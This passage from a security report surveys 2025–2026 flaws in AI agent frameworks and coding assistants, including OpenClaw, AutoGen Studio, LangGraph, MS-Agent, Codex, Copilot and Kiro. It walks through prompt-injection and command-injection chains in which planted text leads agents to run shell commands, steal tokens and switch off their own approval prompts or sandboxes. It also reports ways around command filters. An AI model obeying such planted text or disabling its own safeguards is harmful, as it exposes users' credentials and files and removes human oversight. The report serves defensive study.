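On 9 February, the security company SecurityScorecard published a larger count of 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a community review that largely defends OpenClaw, explains that the scanners recognised OpenClaw by its browser tab icon and also used security certificates and domain records. About 78% of the installations still had one of the two older names, so they probably lacked the January fixes.

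SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of these installations, about 32% of the total, as open to remote code execution. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, and Infosecurity Magazine says 63% were "vulnerable", which may be a broader category. SecurityScorecard also said OpenClaw accepts connections from any network by default. According to the community review, this is true only of the configuration supplied for Docker, a system for running programs in containers. Censys, which has no stake in the dispute, also describes the default as local.

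The highest of these figures came three days later, when Constantinescu (2026) reported more than 135,000 installations in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* and noted a sharp jump from counts published the same day. SecurityScorecard's public dashboard updated every 15 minutes, so articles written hours apart could give very different totals. The company attributes the growth to new users, though some of it may also have occurred because a new scan finds more installations as it covers more of the internet.

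CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 installations in Censys's data on 31 March and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February. However, the February figure came from a different company's scan. Censys's own figures nearly tripled between January and March, though its two searches used different methods. A later estimate from the security company Cyera, reported in ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, ranges from 65,000 to 180,000, which is too wide to show whether exposure rose or fell.

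Some exposed installations were open to anyone. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet in January. The researcher read the credentials for connected services from a configuration file and gained root access inside a container by giving the agent instructions in the chat. A tampered software package also installed OpenClaw on some developers' machines without their choosing it, as the section on Cline describes.

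### AutoJack: the agent opens the page

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, a similar attack on AutoGen Studio, the company's open-source program for building and testing agents. A web page again reaches a local control interface, but the page opens in a browser operated by an agent instead of the user's own browser.

The attack targeted a part of AutoGen Studio that connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. To add a tool, AutoGen Studio may have to start another program on the computer. Its MCP endpoint took the command for this from the connection request and would run any program named there. The endpoint also didn't require a login, even if the user had turned on logins in the settings. The developers had exempted it from the general login check because they expected it to do its own, but nobody had written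 one.

The remaining barrier was an origin check. Unlike OpenClaw's original gateway, AutoGen Studio accepted WebSocket connections only from local addresses. Microsoft says the check stops a malicious page in a person's browser but not one opened by an agent on the same machine, because anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity".

That explanation is hard to reconcile with how browsers work. A browser labels a connection with its origin, the site the page came from, even if an agent is operating the browser, so the check should have refused a page from the attacker's site. Microsoft describes its demonstration as controlled and local, so the page may have passed because it had a local address. The explanation works better for agents that can run code, since a program outside the browser can set a connection's origin to anything.

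To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a malicious page. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio opened the calculator on the developer's desktop. The page's script caused this, so the model didn't have to follow any instructions on the page. An attacker could use prompt injection to send an agent to the page. Microsoft says its filter for injected prompts may catch that step but can't stop the script once the page is open.

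The developers fixed the flaw by storing the command on the server, where a connection request can refer to it but not replace it, and by putting the endpoint behind the normal login check. Microsoft reported no real attacks. It also said the vulnerable code had never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. But The Hacker News (2026) found it there in two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. An ordinary installation doesn't select pre-releases, so the flaw affected only people who had deliberately asked for one. When The Hacker News published its report, PyPI had no fixed version, so they had to get the corrected code from GitHub.

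## LangGraph: forged agent memory runs code on the server

LangGraph is an open-source framework of ready-made code that developers use to build the harness for their own agents. It is made by the company LangChain, which also makes a framework called LangChain. In June 2026, the security company Check Point showed that an attacker could take over some LangGraph servers by requesting an agent's history. The server would load a forged record of the agent's past work, and loading it ran the attacker's command. As with Langflow, the attack didn't need the language model.

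### What an agent saves

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps, and a component called a checkpointer saves a snapshot after each one. LangChain's documentation page *Checkpointers* lists several uses for these snapshots. If a step fails, the agent can restart from the last successful one. An agent can also pause for a person's approval and later continue from the same point. A chatbot can remember earlier messages in a conversation, and a developer can return to an old snapshot to find a mistake or try a different approach.

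Each snapshot, or checkpoint, holds the agent's data at that moment, the steps due to run next, the time, and a reference to the previous checkpoint. It also records details such as the step number and whether the data came from the user's input or the agent's work. An agent that runs two steps saves four checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input, and one after each step.

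An application can fetch all the checkpoints of a conversation, known together as its state history, and filter them by label. LangChain offers several places to store checkpoints. It recommends SQLite, a simple database that needs no separate server, for experiments and local work, and PostgreSQL, a larger database, for production.

### A filter that changed the query

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) explains how Check Point combined two flaws. The first, CVE-2025-67644, was an SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer.

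A filter has two parts, the name of a label ("step") and the value to look for ("2"). LangGraph's developers passed the value safely as a bound parameter, but they pasted the name directly into the query. An apostrophe in the name therefore had the same effect as the one in O'Brien, and whatever followed it became part of the command.

The simplest way to exploit this flaw is to make the filter's condition always true, so that the database returns every checkpoint. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), a copy of LangChain's advisory, gives this as its example and warns that an attacker could run any SQL query against the database. Porat went further by using an SQL command that appends the results of a second query to those of the first. The second query can consist of values the attacker typed in, without reading anything from the database, and LangGraph received these values in the form of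 another checkpoint.

The forged checkpoint existed only in the result of that one query, so an attacker didn't need permission to write to the database, and an investigator who later searched the stored checkpoints wouldn't find it.

A bound parameter would have been safe for the label's name too. An application can also accept only names from a short fixed list, since users usually need to filter by only a few known labels. Porat found that the code also pasted values into the query in a few places where it expected a number, such as the maximum number of results. Python doesn't enforce this, so text could get through. LangChain switched these to bound parameters as well, though it didn't class them as vulnerabilities.

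### Stored data that named a function

The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was in how LangGraph turned a stored checkpoint back into program objects. By default, it stores checkpoints in MessagePack, a compact format for numbers, text and lists. Agents also use other objects, such as dates and developer-defined types, so LangGraph added an extension for them. For each one, the stored data contained the name of a Python module, the name of a class or function in that module, and a value. When LangGraph loaded the checkpoint, it looked up that class or function and called it with the value.

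This works well for a date, because a Python program creates a date by calling the date type with the right values. But Python calls functions the same way, and one of its standard functions runs a shell command. If the stored data named that function, LangGraph called it. The developers had switched off pickle, Python's built-in storage format, which is notorious for this problem, but their own extension reintroduced it.

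The safe alternative is a fixed list of permitted types. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, describes a strict mode that loads only harmless built-in types, such as dates and network addresses, and types declared in the developer's agent, even if the stored data specifies others.

However, strict mode is optional. The version that officially fixes the flaw still loads unlisted types by default and only logs a warning. According to that warning, which forum user sog quotes in *How to register type in langgraph*, a future version will block these types. LangChain probably chose this default because strict mode could stop existing agents from loading their own saved work. An owner who installs the update and changes nothing else must still keep attackers away from the stored data to prevent code execution. LangChain now warns in its reference pages that anyone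 who can write to the checkpoint database may be able to run code.

OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* describes an earlier code execution flaw in another of the same component's storage modes, which version 3.0 of the checkpoint package fixed. A later flaw, in loading checkpoints stored as JSON, a common text format, could also lead to code execution if an attacker altered the stored data, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026). It appeared on 16 June 2026, five days after Porat wrote that data stored as JSON couldn't lead to code execution. Version 4.1.1 fixed it.

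### Who was exposed

The chain worked only if the organisation ran LangGraph on its own server, stored checkpoints with the SQLite checkpointer, and let users of its application request state history with a filter they controlled. According to OSV's copy of the advisory, users had to control the filter's label names. An application that fixed those names and let users choose only the values was safe.

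LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was unaffected because it stores checkpoints in PostgreSQL instead of using the faulty SQLite checkpointer, and customers can't substitute their own checkpointer.

Nobody has published a count of servers that met all three conditions. Porat says LangGraph is downloaded more than 50 million times a month, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and the SQLite checkpointer is a separate package that LangChain recommends for experiments. The number of vulnerable servers was probably a tiny fraction of that figure. Those servers had little other protection. According to Check Point, a self-hosted LangGraph server has no built-in login, so the owner has to add one. An intruder could take the agent's keys for model providers, its past conversations and any customer records it had handled.

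LangChain argued in its December advisory that the SQL injection might not give attackers much, because users who can choose label names "likely already have legitimate access to query the checkpoint database". That is doubtful even for reading data, since a search box for a user's own conversations isn't meant to expose other people's. The argument doesn't hold for the full attack chain, because permission to search a database doesn't include permission to run commands on the server.

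### Why one fix was enough

Porat reported both flaws on 19 November 2025. Other researchers found them independently at about the same time. LangChain released a fix for the SQL injection on 10 December, in version 3.0.1 of the SQLite package, and one for the deserialization flaw on 5 March 2026, in LangGraph 1.0.10.

The December fix already broke the chain. An attacker can exploit the deserialization flaw only by supplying the data that LangGraph loads, and Porat used the SQL injection to do that. Without the injection, an attacker would first need write access to the database, for example through stolen credentials.

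In March, LangChain therefore called the deserialization flaw a "post-exploitation" issue and said it knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments and had no evidence of real attacks. This was a fair description for servers with the December update, but Porat had found a practical way to exploit servers without it. LangChain also wrote in the advisory that an attacker must be able to write to the store, which was wrong for those servers because the forged checkpoint never entered the store.

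The severity scores also rate each flaw separately. The SQL injection has an official CVSS score of 7.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives the deserialization flaw 6.8, a medium rating. The 7.3 is based on an attacker who can read data but barely change anything, which is true of the injection alone. The 6.8 is based on an attacker who gains total control of the application but needs high privileges to start with, because someone has to plant the data. When the two flaws are chained, the injection removes the need for those privileges, and the deserialization flaw turns a data leak into code execution.

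Under the same scoring rules, a single flaw that let someone with an ordinary account run code over the network and take full control of the application would score 8.8, or 9.8 if the attacker needed no account. An organisation that rushes only critical patches would have left both LangGraph fixes for later.

Other databases rate the flaws slightly differently. vuln.today's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint CVE-2025-67644* (2025) rates the injection 7.8, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23498 · Langgraph · Langgraph* (2026) rates the deserialization flaw 7.2, assuming an attacker can reach it from anywhere on the network. Neither score accounts for the other flaw.

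### The Redis flaw

Porat reported a third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, in the checkpointer for Redis, another kind of database. The mistake was similar, except that the Redis checkpointer pasted both the filter's names and values into its query. An attacker could add an "or" to the search so that it matched every conversation, not just the attacker's own.

Porat demonstrates code execution only with SQLite, although Check Point's summary says the chain works with either SQLite or Redis. The Redis advisory, as reproduced in Kodem's *CVE-2026-27022*, describes a leak of other users' conversations in a JavaScript package, not code execution, and gives it a severity score of 6.5. LangChain fixed the Redis flaw on 20 February 2026 in version 1.0.2, which marks special characters in a filter as ordinary text.

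### Eleven flaws in six frameworks

The LangGraph work was part of a larger study. On 5 August 2026, Porat and Shahar Tal, Check Point's head of agentic security innovation, presented eleven vulnerabilities at the Black Hat security conference in a talk that Forkast (2026) calls *No Tools Required*. The flaws were in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), and Microsoft's AutoGen and Agent Framework. The title refers to the study's focus on flaws in the frameworks themselves, which can affect agents even without the kind of badly made tool that many attacks depend on.

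Unsafe deserialization came up repeatedly. In the Nexus Podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal describes a LangChain case in which the attacker asks the agent to call a tool with certain parameters. The request looks innocent, so a filter for prompt injections may let it through. When LangChain saves the call and loads it again, it creates an object the attacker chose. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, one user could plant data in a checkpoint through prompt injection, and the data ran as code when another user rewound a session. Microsoft changed the framework to block this and paid a $10,000 bounty.

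In the CrewAI case, an agent that opened a PDF passed it to a library that had contained a flaw since about 2005. CrewAI's developers only wanted the text, and Tal thinks they didn't realise that the library's text function also processed images, fonts and compressed data, any of which an attacker can craft.

Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, lists three more old classes of flaw from the talk. Server-side request forgery makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach directly. Path traversal uses a file name that leads outside the intended folder, as in one of the Langflow flaws. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, so an attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data.

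Google's ADK included an assistant for developers that could write files, and its web interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it could send requests. The interface didn't appear in ADK's list of applications, so an owner could easily overlook it. An attacker could get the assistant to write a Python file that ran when ADK loaded it, and could then read the keys and Google cloud credentials available to the program. ADK's standard command for moving an agent to Google's cloud also published the unprotected interface.

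According to Callahan, Google at first refused to class this as a bug, then released a partial fix and paid $3,133.70. Morphic's *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), which relies on The Register's report of the talk, also says that Google disputed the finding before making changes, but notes that no advisory from Google confirms this sequence. Neither account gives Google's reasons. Because the framework's own command puts the tool on the open internet, it would be a weak defence to say that a development tool isn't meant to be there. Langflow's developers had made the same assumption about automatic login.

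Neither the Google flaw nor the Microsoft one had a CVE number at the time of the talk. Microsoft said the Agent Framework wasn't yet generally available when Check Point reported the flaw. Tal describes a third case from a separate Check Point talk, in which the researchers could read other customers' secrets on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' code on shared machines. Cloudflare rated two findings critical and paid for them, but issued no CVE number or advisory, citing the project's policy. Cloudflare also distributes the underlying software for others to run. Someone still using a version from January would get no automatic warning, because the tools that check for outdated software rely on CVE numbers and advisories.

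### The model or the harness

Tal expects many more agent failures, but thinks "very few of them will be the model's fault". In Tal's view, the models' own defences have become fairly reliable, while the software around them has had far less scrutiny than web browsers have had over three decades. Check Point's study can't establish what share of failures are the model's fault, because the researchers looked only at frameworks. They did find flaws there. Over the whole project, Check Point reported 21 findings and received 12 CVE numbers.

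Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, came to a different conclusion about frameworks. It built the same application in CrewAI and AutoGen and attacked both versions in the same ways. Most attacks worked regardless of the framework, and Unit 42 blamed insecure designs, misconfigurations and unsafe tools. The two results can both be right, because Unit 42 compared finished applications while Check Point searched the frameworks' code for errors. In both cases, much of the weakness is in ordinary software and how people assemble it, which a better model wouldn't fix.

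In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add broader evidence for this argument with a source-code audit of runtimes, their term for the harness of an agent that runs on the user's own computer. They argue that an agent can be unsafe even if each of its parts works correctly. For example, a model's refusal has no effect if the code that reads its answer drops the refusal, and a permission check can't prevent an action that has already happened.

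The researchers studied the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and could recover the faulty code for 446 of them. They sorted possible flaws into five categories: untrusted text entering prompts or memory, unsafe running of tools, weak isolation, unsafe network traffic and logs, and missing checks on who is asking. The most common type was a faulty authorisation check, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30. Twelve of the 446 flaws were critical and 134 were high severity.

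The researchers then tested whether automatic scanners could find such flaws. They added 47 rules for agents to Semgrep and 30 to CodeQL, two widely used programs that search source code for risky patterns. They based the rules on 229 advisories published before April and tested them once on the 217 that followed.

| Scanner | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the agent rules added |
|---|---|---|
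| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Standard rules detect mistakes typical of websites, but agents do different things, such as loading add-ons or inserting a folder's name into a prompt. The new rules worked about as well on the later flaws as on those the researchers had studied, so they weren't just fitted to OpenClaw's code. The rules did worst where the code looks normal but doesn't show what its developers intended. For example, a list of forbidden commands doesn't show that one is missing.

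These detection rates are generous because a scanner got credit for any alert in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the alert concerned something else. On OpenClaw's full code in June, each scanner raised at least about 3,500 alerts. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 from each scanner, and only three of each 25 matched the kind of flaw the alert's rule described.

The audit covers only one agent, and all 446 flaws were in code by definition, so it doesn't measure how often the model is to blame. OpenClaw's fame also attracted researchers, which must have raised the number of advisories. Even so, more than 400 code flaws in three and a half months make it hard to justify taking the harness for granted, as most of the papers in the review by Hossain and colleagues did.

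Unlike prompt injection, harness flaws can usually be fixed permanently. Tal says most of the fixes in Check Point's study were simple, often just adding a missing check. AI models now find and repair such errors quickly, but Tal expects most important projects to take one to three years to adopt the models for routine use, because people still have to review the results. That review is a large part of the work when false alarms are as common as they were in the OpenClaw audit.

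## MS-Agent and Codex: text passed to a shell becomes a command

LangGraph's SQL injection flaw caused a database to treat part of a label's name as a query. A shell can similarly run data as a command, and agents use shells constantly because a shell tool gives the model access to almost everything on a computer. Researchers published two such flaws in March 2026. In MS-Agent, an open-source agent framework, the attacker's text reached the shell through the model. In OpenAI's Codex, the text was the name of a code branch, which the harness passed to a shell without involving the model.

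### What a shell does before it runs anything

A shell interprets a line of text before acting on it. It splits the line into words at the spaces, replaces certain names with stored values, and removes quotation marks. If the line contains a nested command, the shell runs that command and inserts its output. After these steps, it starts a program and gives it the resulting words, called arguments.

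Suppose an application prints files by adding the chosen file name to the word "print" and sending the result to a shell. If the user picks "old notes.txt", the shell splits this into two names, "old" and "notes.txt", and the application may accidentally print the wrong document. An attacker who can choose the file name can add a separator and a second command to it, as in the earlier folder name example.

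Quotation marks around the file name would fix the problem with the space, but a quotation mark inside the name ends the quotation early. Programmers can also escape the name, which means marking every special character in it as ordinary text, but they have to get every character right. Or the application can skip the shell and give the operating system the program's name and a list of arguments. A file name like "old notes.txt" then arrives as a single argument, whatever characters it contains.

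### MS-Agent: a list of forbidden commands

MS-Agent comes from ModelScope, a platform for sharing AI models. Before MS-Agent's Shell tool runs a command that the model proposes, it checks the command's text against a denylist, a set of patterns for dangerous commands. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains in *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) that an attacker could write a harmful command that matched none of the patterns.

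The attacker could plant the command in a document or a piece of code, without direct access to the agent, and wait for someone to ask MS-Agent to summarise or analyse it. If the model then passed the command to the Shell tool, the command ran with all of MS-Agent's permissions. The attack combined indirect prompt injection with command injection, like IBM's break-in through a bug report. In SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*, Itamar Yochpaz, who discovered the flaw (CVE-2026-2256), describes denylists of this kind as a known unsafe design.

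CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published its note on 2 March without receiving a statement or patch. The flaw affects every version up to and including 1.6.0rc1, a test release from February. ModelScope released 1.6.0 on 23 March, and Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package* (2026) tells users to upgrade to it.

It is unclear whether 1.6.0 fixes anything. ModelScope's *MS-Agent*, the project's PyPI page, lists the release's new features but no security fix. OSV's July record, *PYSEC-2026-2668* (2026), lists 1.6.0rc1 as the last affected version but no fixed version. Snyk may have assumed that the next release was safe. Such listings can be wrong, as with Langflow 1.8.2. ModelScope's *Security Policy* covers unsafe tool execution and prompt injection, but the project had published no advisories by 1 April. CERT/CC hadn't revised its note by 30 August.

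The official severity score seems low for the flaw CERT/CC describes. OSV lists a CVSS score of 6.5, based on limited harm to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. But CERT/CC says an attacker could run any command, change system files and steal data. If all three kinds of harm were rated high and everything else stayed the same, the score would be 9.8. Attackers may still have little interest in MS-Agent. Snyk's page lists a 0.76% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, as estimated by EPSS, a public forecasting model.

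CERT/CC advises owners to use MS-Agent only with content they trust or have checked. That would rule out much of its intended use, since one of its main features is research on the open web. CERT/CC also recommends running the agent in a sandbox or with as few permissions as possible, and replacing the denylist with a strict allowlist, which permits only listed commands.

### Codex: a branch name that ran during setup

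In the hosted version of Codex, the user chooses a repository (a project's stored code and history) and a branch (a named version of that code). Codex then creates a container and uses the user's GitHub token to copy the repository into it.

Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that Codex put the branch name into a shell command without sanitizing it. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, a command hidden in the name ran while the container was copying the repository, before the model had started on the task. The attack didn't depend on how the model responded to the branch name, so neither safety training nor a filter for prompt injections would have helped.

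The injected command could read the token in the container and send it to the attacker's server. The token expired quickly but carried broad permissions. According to The Hacker News (2026), BeyondTrust's chief security architect, Kinnaird McQuade, said the attack gave read and write access to a victim's entire codebase. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* adds that the researchers automated the theft, so an attacker could use a token before it expired and compromise several people working on the same repository.

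To attack other people this way, an attacker had to be able to create a branch in a repository that those people used with Codex. GitHub doesn't allow ordinary spaces in branch names, but the researchers found a way to write a command without them. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) notes that the attack also hid the command from the user with special characters that look like blank space. These pushed the command out of view, so the Codex interface showed only "main", a common name for a project's principal branch. An attacker who could make the malicious branch the repository's default would affect more users.

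The attack also worked through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. If someone mentioned Codex in a comment on a pull request, Codex started a separate container to review the change. The branch name ran as a command there too and exposed a different token, which belongs to the installed Codex app rather than to a single user.

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025. OpenAI rated it critical and made its first fixes within a week. SC Media says OpenAI finished fixing the branch-name problem in January, and The Hacker News says it had patched the flaw by 5 February. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) says OpenAI improved its input checks and its escaping of text sent to the shell, which stops the injection. OpenAI also limited what the tokens can do, how long they last and how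 exposed they are inside the container, so another flaw of this kind would do less damage. BeyondTrust demonstrated the attack but didn't report any real attacks.

If the proxy that Xu and colleagues describe had held the token, the injected command could not have copied it. The command could still have changed the code in the container.

### Eleven agents and their filters

MS-Agent's denylist was a common design. *GuardFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 30 June 2026, examined eleven open-source agents that run shell commands. It began with Hermes and added ten of the most popular coding and computer-use agents. Ten of the eleven could let a harmful command through to the shell. Five of those ten had no filter or relied on a container instead, so at most five filters failed.

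| Protection | Agents | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | 16 of 16 test commands in opencode, 22 of 23 in Goose |
| Patterns compared after splitting the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 in Cline's stricter setting, 8 of 13 in its looser one; 4 of 18 in Roo-Code |
| The user's approval only | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Any command, in an automatic mode |
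| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Any command, after the user switches the container off |
| Analysis of the command's structure | Continue | None of 21 in the default mode |

The three raw-text filters failed because they checked the text before the shell interpreted it. A filter searches for the name of a dangerous program, but an attacker can write the line so that the name appears only after the shell has removed the quotation marks or filled in the stored values. Adding patterns doesn't help much. Hermes had 30, and every type of bypass Adversa AI tried worked on it. The filters that split commands into words did better, but they missed some nested commands and couldn't detect when a particular option makes an ordinary program destructive.

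Adversa AI then ran live attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, planting instructions in places such as README files, build files and the output of connected tools. These attacks worked only if the model complied. It refused direct requests to run a destructive command but often ran the same command when it looked like a routine build step. In one test with Cline, the model recognised a planted instruction and ran only a harmless search. When the researchers reworded the instruction as an official directive, the model ran a version that deleted files.

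Most of the attacks also required the agent to run in an automatic mode or with its container switched off. Developers commonly use both settings in build pipelines, where nobody can approve commands. With Aider, a malicious repository could include a settings file that turned on automatic testing and set the attacker's command as the test.

### Why Continue held

Continue, a coding assistant, splits a command into words much as the shell will before judging its safety. It asks the user before running a command that contains a variable the shell will fill in later. It applies the same rules to nested commands and never treats a command as safer than one nested inside it. It also asks before sending output to a program that would run it as code, and it blocks a fixed list of destructive commands regardless of the user's settings.

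When the parsing can't determine what a command will do, Continue asks a person to approve it. In the default mode of its code-editor extension, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, which runs commands that would otherwise need approval, 18 of the same 24 ran or would have run, and only the six on the fixed list stayed blocked. Adversa AI calls this type of filter the only sound, always-on defence in its survey, but in its own test most of the protection depended on someone answering the prompts.

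Those prompts are frequent because harmless commands often contain stored values or nested commands. Adversa AI acknowledges that frequent prompts lead developers to use automatic modes.

Even a perfect parser checks only the command itself. In the attack on Plandex, the model ran a standard command to test the project. The command's text contained nothing suspicious because the harmful step was inside the project's build file.

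### Which remedy fits which flaw

The best fix for a flaw like the one in Codex is to run the program without a shell. The program to run was known in advance, and the branch name was only one of its inputs. Passing the name as a separate argument would have kept it from being run as a second command.

Running commands without a shell doesn't prevent every attack. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits reports that most agent systems it examined already ran approved commands this way. Attackers could still supply an argument that the program would read as an option, and some common search and testing tools have options that start other programs. Trail of Bits used this method to run code on three popular, unnamed agents, with a single prompt each and without triggering a request for approval. The usual fix is an argument separator, a standard marker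 after which many programs treat everything as plain data.

A separator works when the developer writes the command and the model fills in one value, such as a search term. It can't protect a general shell tool like MS-Agent's, because the model writes the whole command, including the options. The allowlist CERT/CC suggests has the same weakness, since Trail of Bits' attacks used commands already on such lists. The firm calls allowlists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox.

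Trail of Bits therefore ranks isolation first. A sandbox limits what any command can reach, so nobody has to predict what the command will do. In Adversa AI's test, SWE-agent ran a command to delete everything, which destroyed the contents of its container but left the computer untouched. Codex was also running in a container, but the attacker could still steal the token because the token was inside the container. The container also has to block outgoing traffic. According to The Hacker News, Check Point found that ChatGPT's code-running environment, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet, could leak data through the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026.

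Adversa AI prefers parsing because many developers run agents directly on their own computers, where the agent works on the same files they want to protect. As a stopgap for these developers, it suggests starting the agent with a different home folder, so that the agent doesn't find the login keys and cloud credentials that programs normally keep in the developer's usual one. This works even in automatic mode.

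## Coding assistants hijacked by the files and error reports they read

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, a coding assistant does more than a plain text editor, which mostly just displays the files. The assistant looks for instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and adds their contents to the model's prompt. It may also load project settings, such as which commands need no approval and which tool programs to start. Because its job is to edit files, it can often change those instructions and settings too.

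Developers often open strangers' projects, for example to try a library or take a coding test for a job. Hyrax's *Cursor RCE via Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code review, mentions a fake job test that the security team Mitiga Labs analysed in June. Text in files that assistants read by default was enough to make an assistant collect Amazon cloud credentials and send them out in under two minutes, though the project contained no conventional malware.

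### Copilot switches off its own approval prompts

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In mid-2025, Copilot's agent mode asked for approval before running shell commands, but it could create and change files in the project folder without asking. VS Code kept some of its settings in that folder, including one that turned off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation. Microsoft had labelled this setting experimental but included it in the ordinary version of the editor.

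Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security research blog post, explains how an attacker could use this combination, now known as CVE-2025-53773. The attacker plants instructions in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. When the developer asks Copilot about it, the model follows the planted instructions and proposes an edit to the settings file. The harness makes this edit, like any other, without the developer's approval, and the new setting takes effect immediately. The model then proposes a shell command, which no longer needs approval. One demonstration opened a calculator, and another put the developer's machine under remote control.

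The attacker who took over OpenClaw also turned off the approval prompts, but needed a stolen token to do it, whereas Copilot already had the necessary permission. Microsoft had treated file edits as low-risk and made no exception for the file that determined which actions counted as risky.

A developer could have spotted the planted text in the simplest version of the attack. The researcher also tried writing it in invisible characters. The invisible version worked several times but was much less reliable, because models often refused and VS Code showed a warning about unusual characters.

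The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk had found it independently. MITRE's copy of the official record includes a CISA assessment from 13 August that lists no known exploitation. In November, Marzuk announced a way around the August fix, according to posts collected by Intruder, and Microsoft fixed that separately as CVE-2025-64660.

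Choosing a more resistant model wouldn't have been enough to stop the Copilot attack. The Stack quotes the GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, who found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted test attacks best but could still be tricked reliably. Stepankin concluded that users must keep watching and confirming what the model does, a safeguard the Copilot attack removed.

### Kiro repeats the mistake

Kiro is a code editor from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, with a built-in agent. Embrace The Red tested it on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released it, and found the same weakness. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, the agent could write to two files in the project folder without approval. One listed the shell commands that needed no approval, so planted text could make the agent add every command to the list. The other listed the MCP servers that supplied the agent's tools and the command to start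 each one. Kiro ran a newly added command as soon as the file was saved. AWS fixed both problems by 5 August but issued no CVE.

*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a similar attack that still worked in early 2026. In the demonstration, a developer asked Kiro to fetch a page of documentation and follow its instructions, and approved the fetch. The page contained further instructions in tiny white text. Kiro followed them, adding a program to its MCP settings and starting it without asking the developer to approve the change. In some cases a warning appeared, but Kiro loaded the new settings whatever the developer answered. The attack succeeded within one or two attempts.

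This time the settings file was in the user's home folder instead of the project. In 2025, Embrace The Red had advised AWS to move sensitive settings, such as the list of approved commands, to the user's profile. That stops a malicious project from supplying those settings, but it doesn't help if the agent can write to the profile.

Fishbein and Eran Segal of Kodem Security reported the flaw on 11 February 2026. AWS wrote on 3 April that the latest release fixed it, and the researchers confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130.

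AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a third variant, in which Kiro could write to files that run automatically when someone opens a project, such as VS Code's list of automated tasks. Embrace The Red had warned Microsoft about that file a year earlier. Kiro 0.11 fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity score as 8.8.

Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026) attributes this CVE to Fishbein and dates its disclosure to 22 July. But AWS published its bulletin on 2 June and credited a different company, Cymulate. Fishbein also wrote on 20 July that Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE for the settings attack. Since both fixes arrived in version 0.11 or one of its updates, a single change may have fixed both vulnerabilities.

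Fixing one file at a time has the same weakness as MS-Agent's list of forbidden commands, because the assistant's developers must think of every file that could lead to code execution. Some of those files may belong to other products. Many programmers use several assistants in one folder, and Embrace The Red points out that one assistant could rewrite another's settings.

The problem extends beyond Microsoft and Amazon. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported that planted text could get an agent running on DeepSeek's harness to switch off the sandbox protecting the user's files (*DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox*). By July, according to a count cited by Hyrax, the security company AppSentinels had found the same sequence in at least eight major coding tools, in which untrusted text leads to a changed setting, a weaker safeguard and then a command.

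### Cursor's sandbox and its severity scores

Cursor, another code editor with an agent, ran the agent's commands in a sandbox that let them write only inside the project folder. Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, found two ways around this limit.

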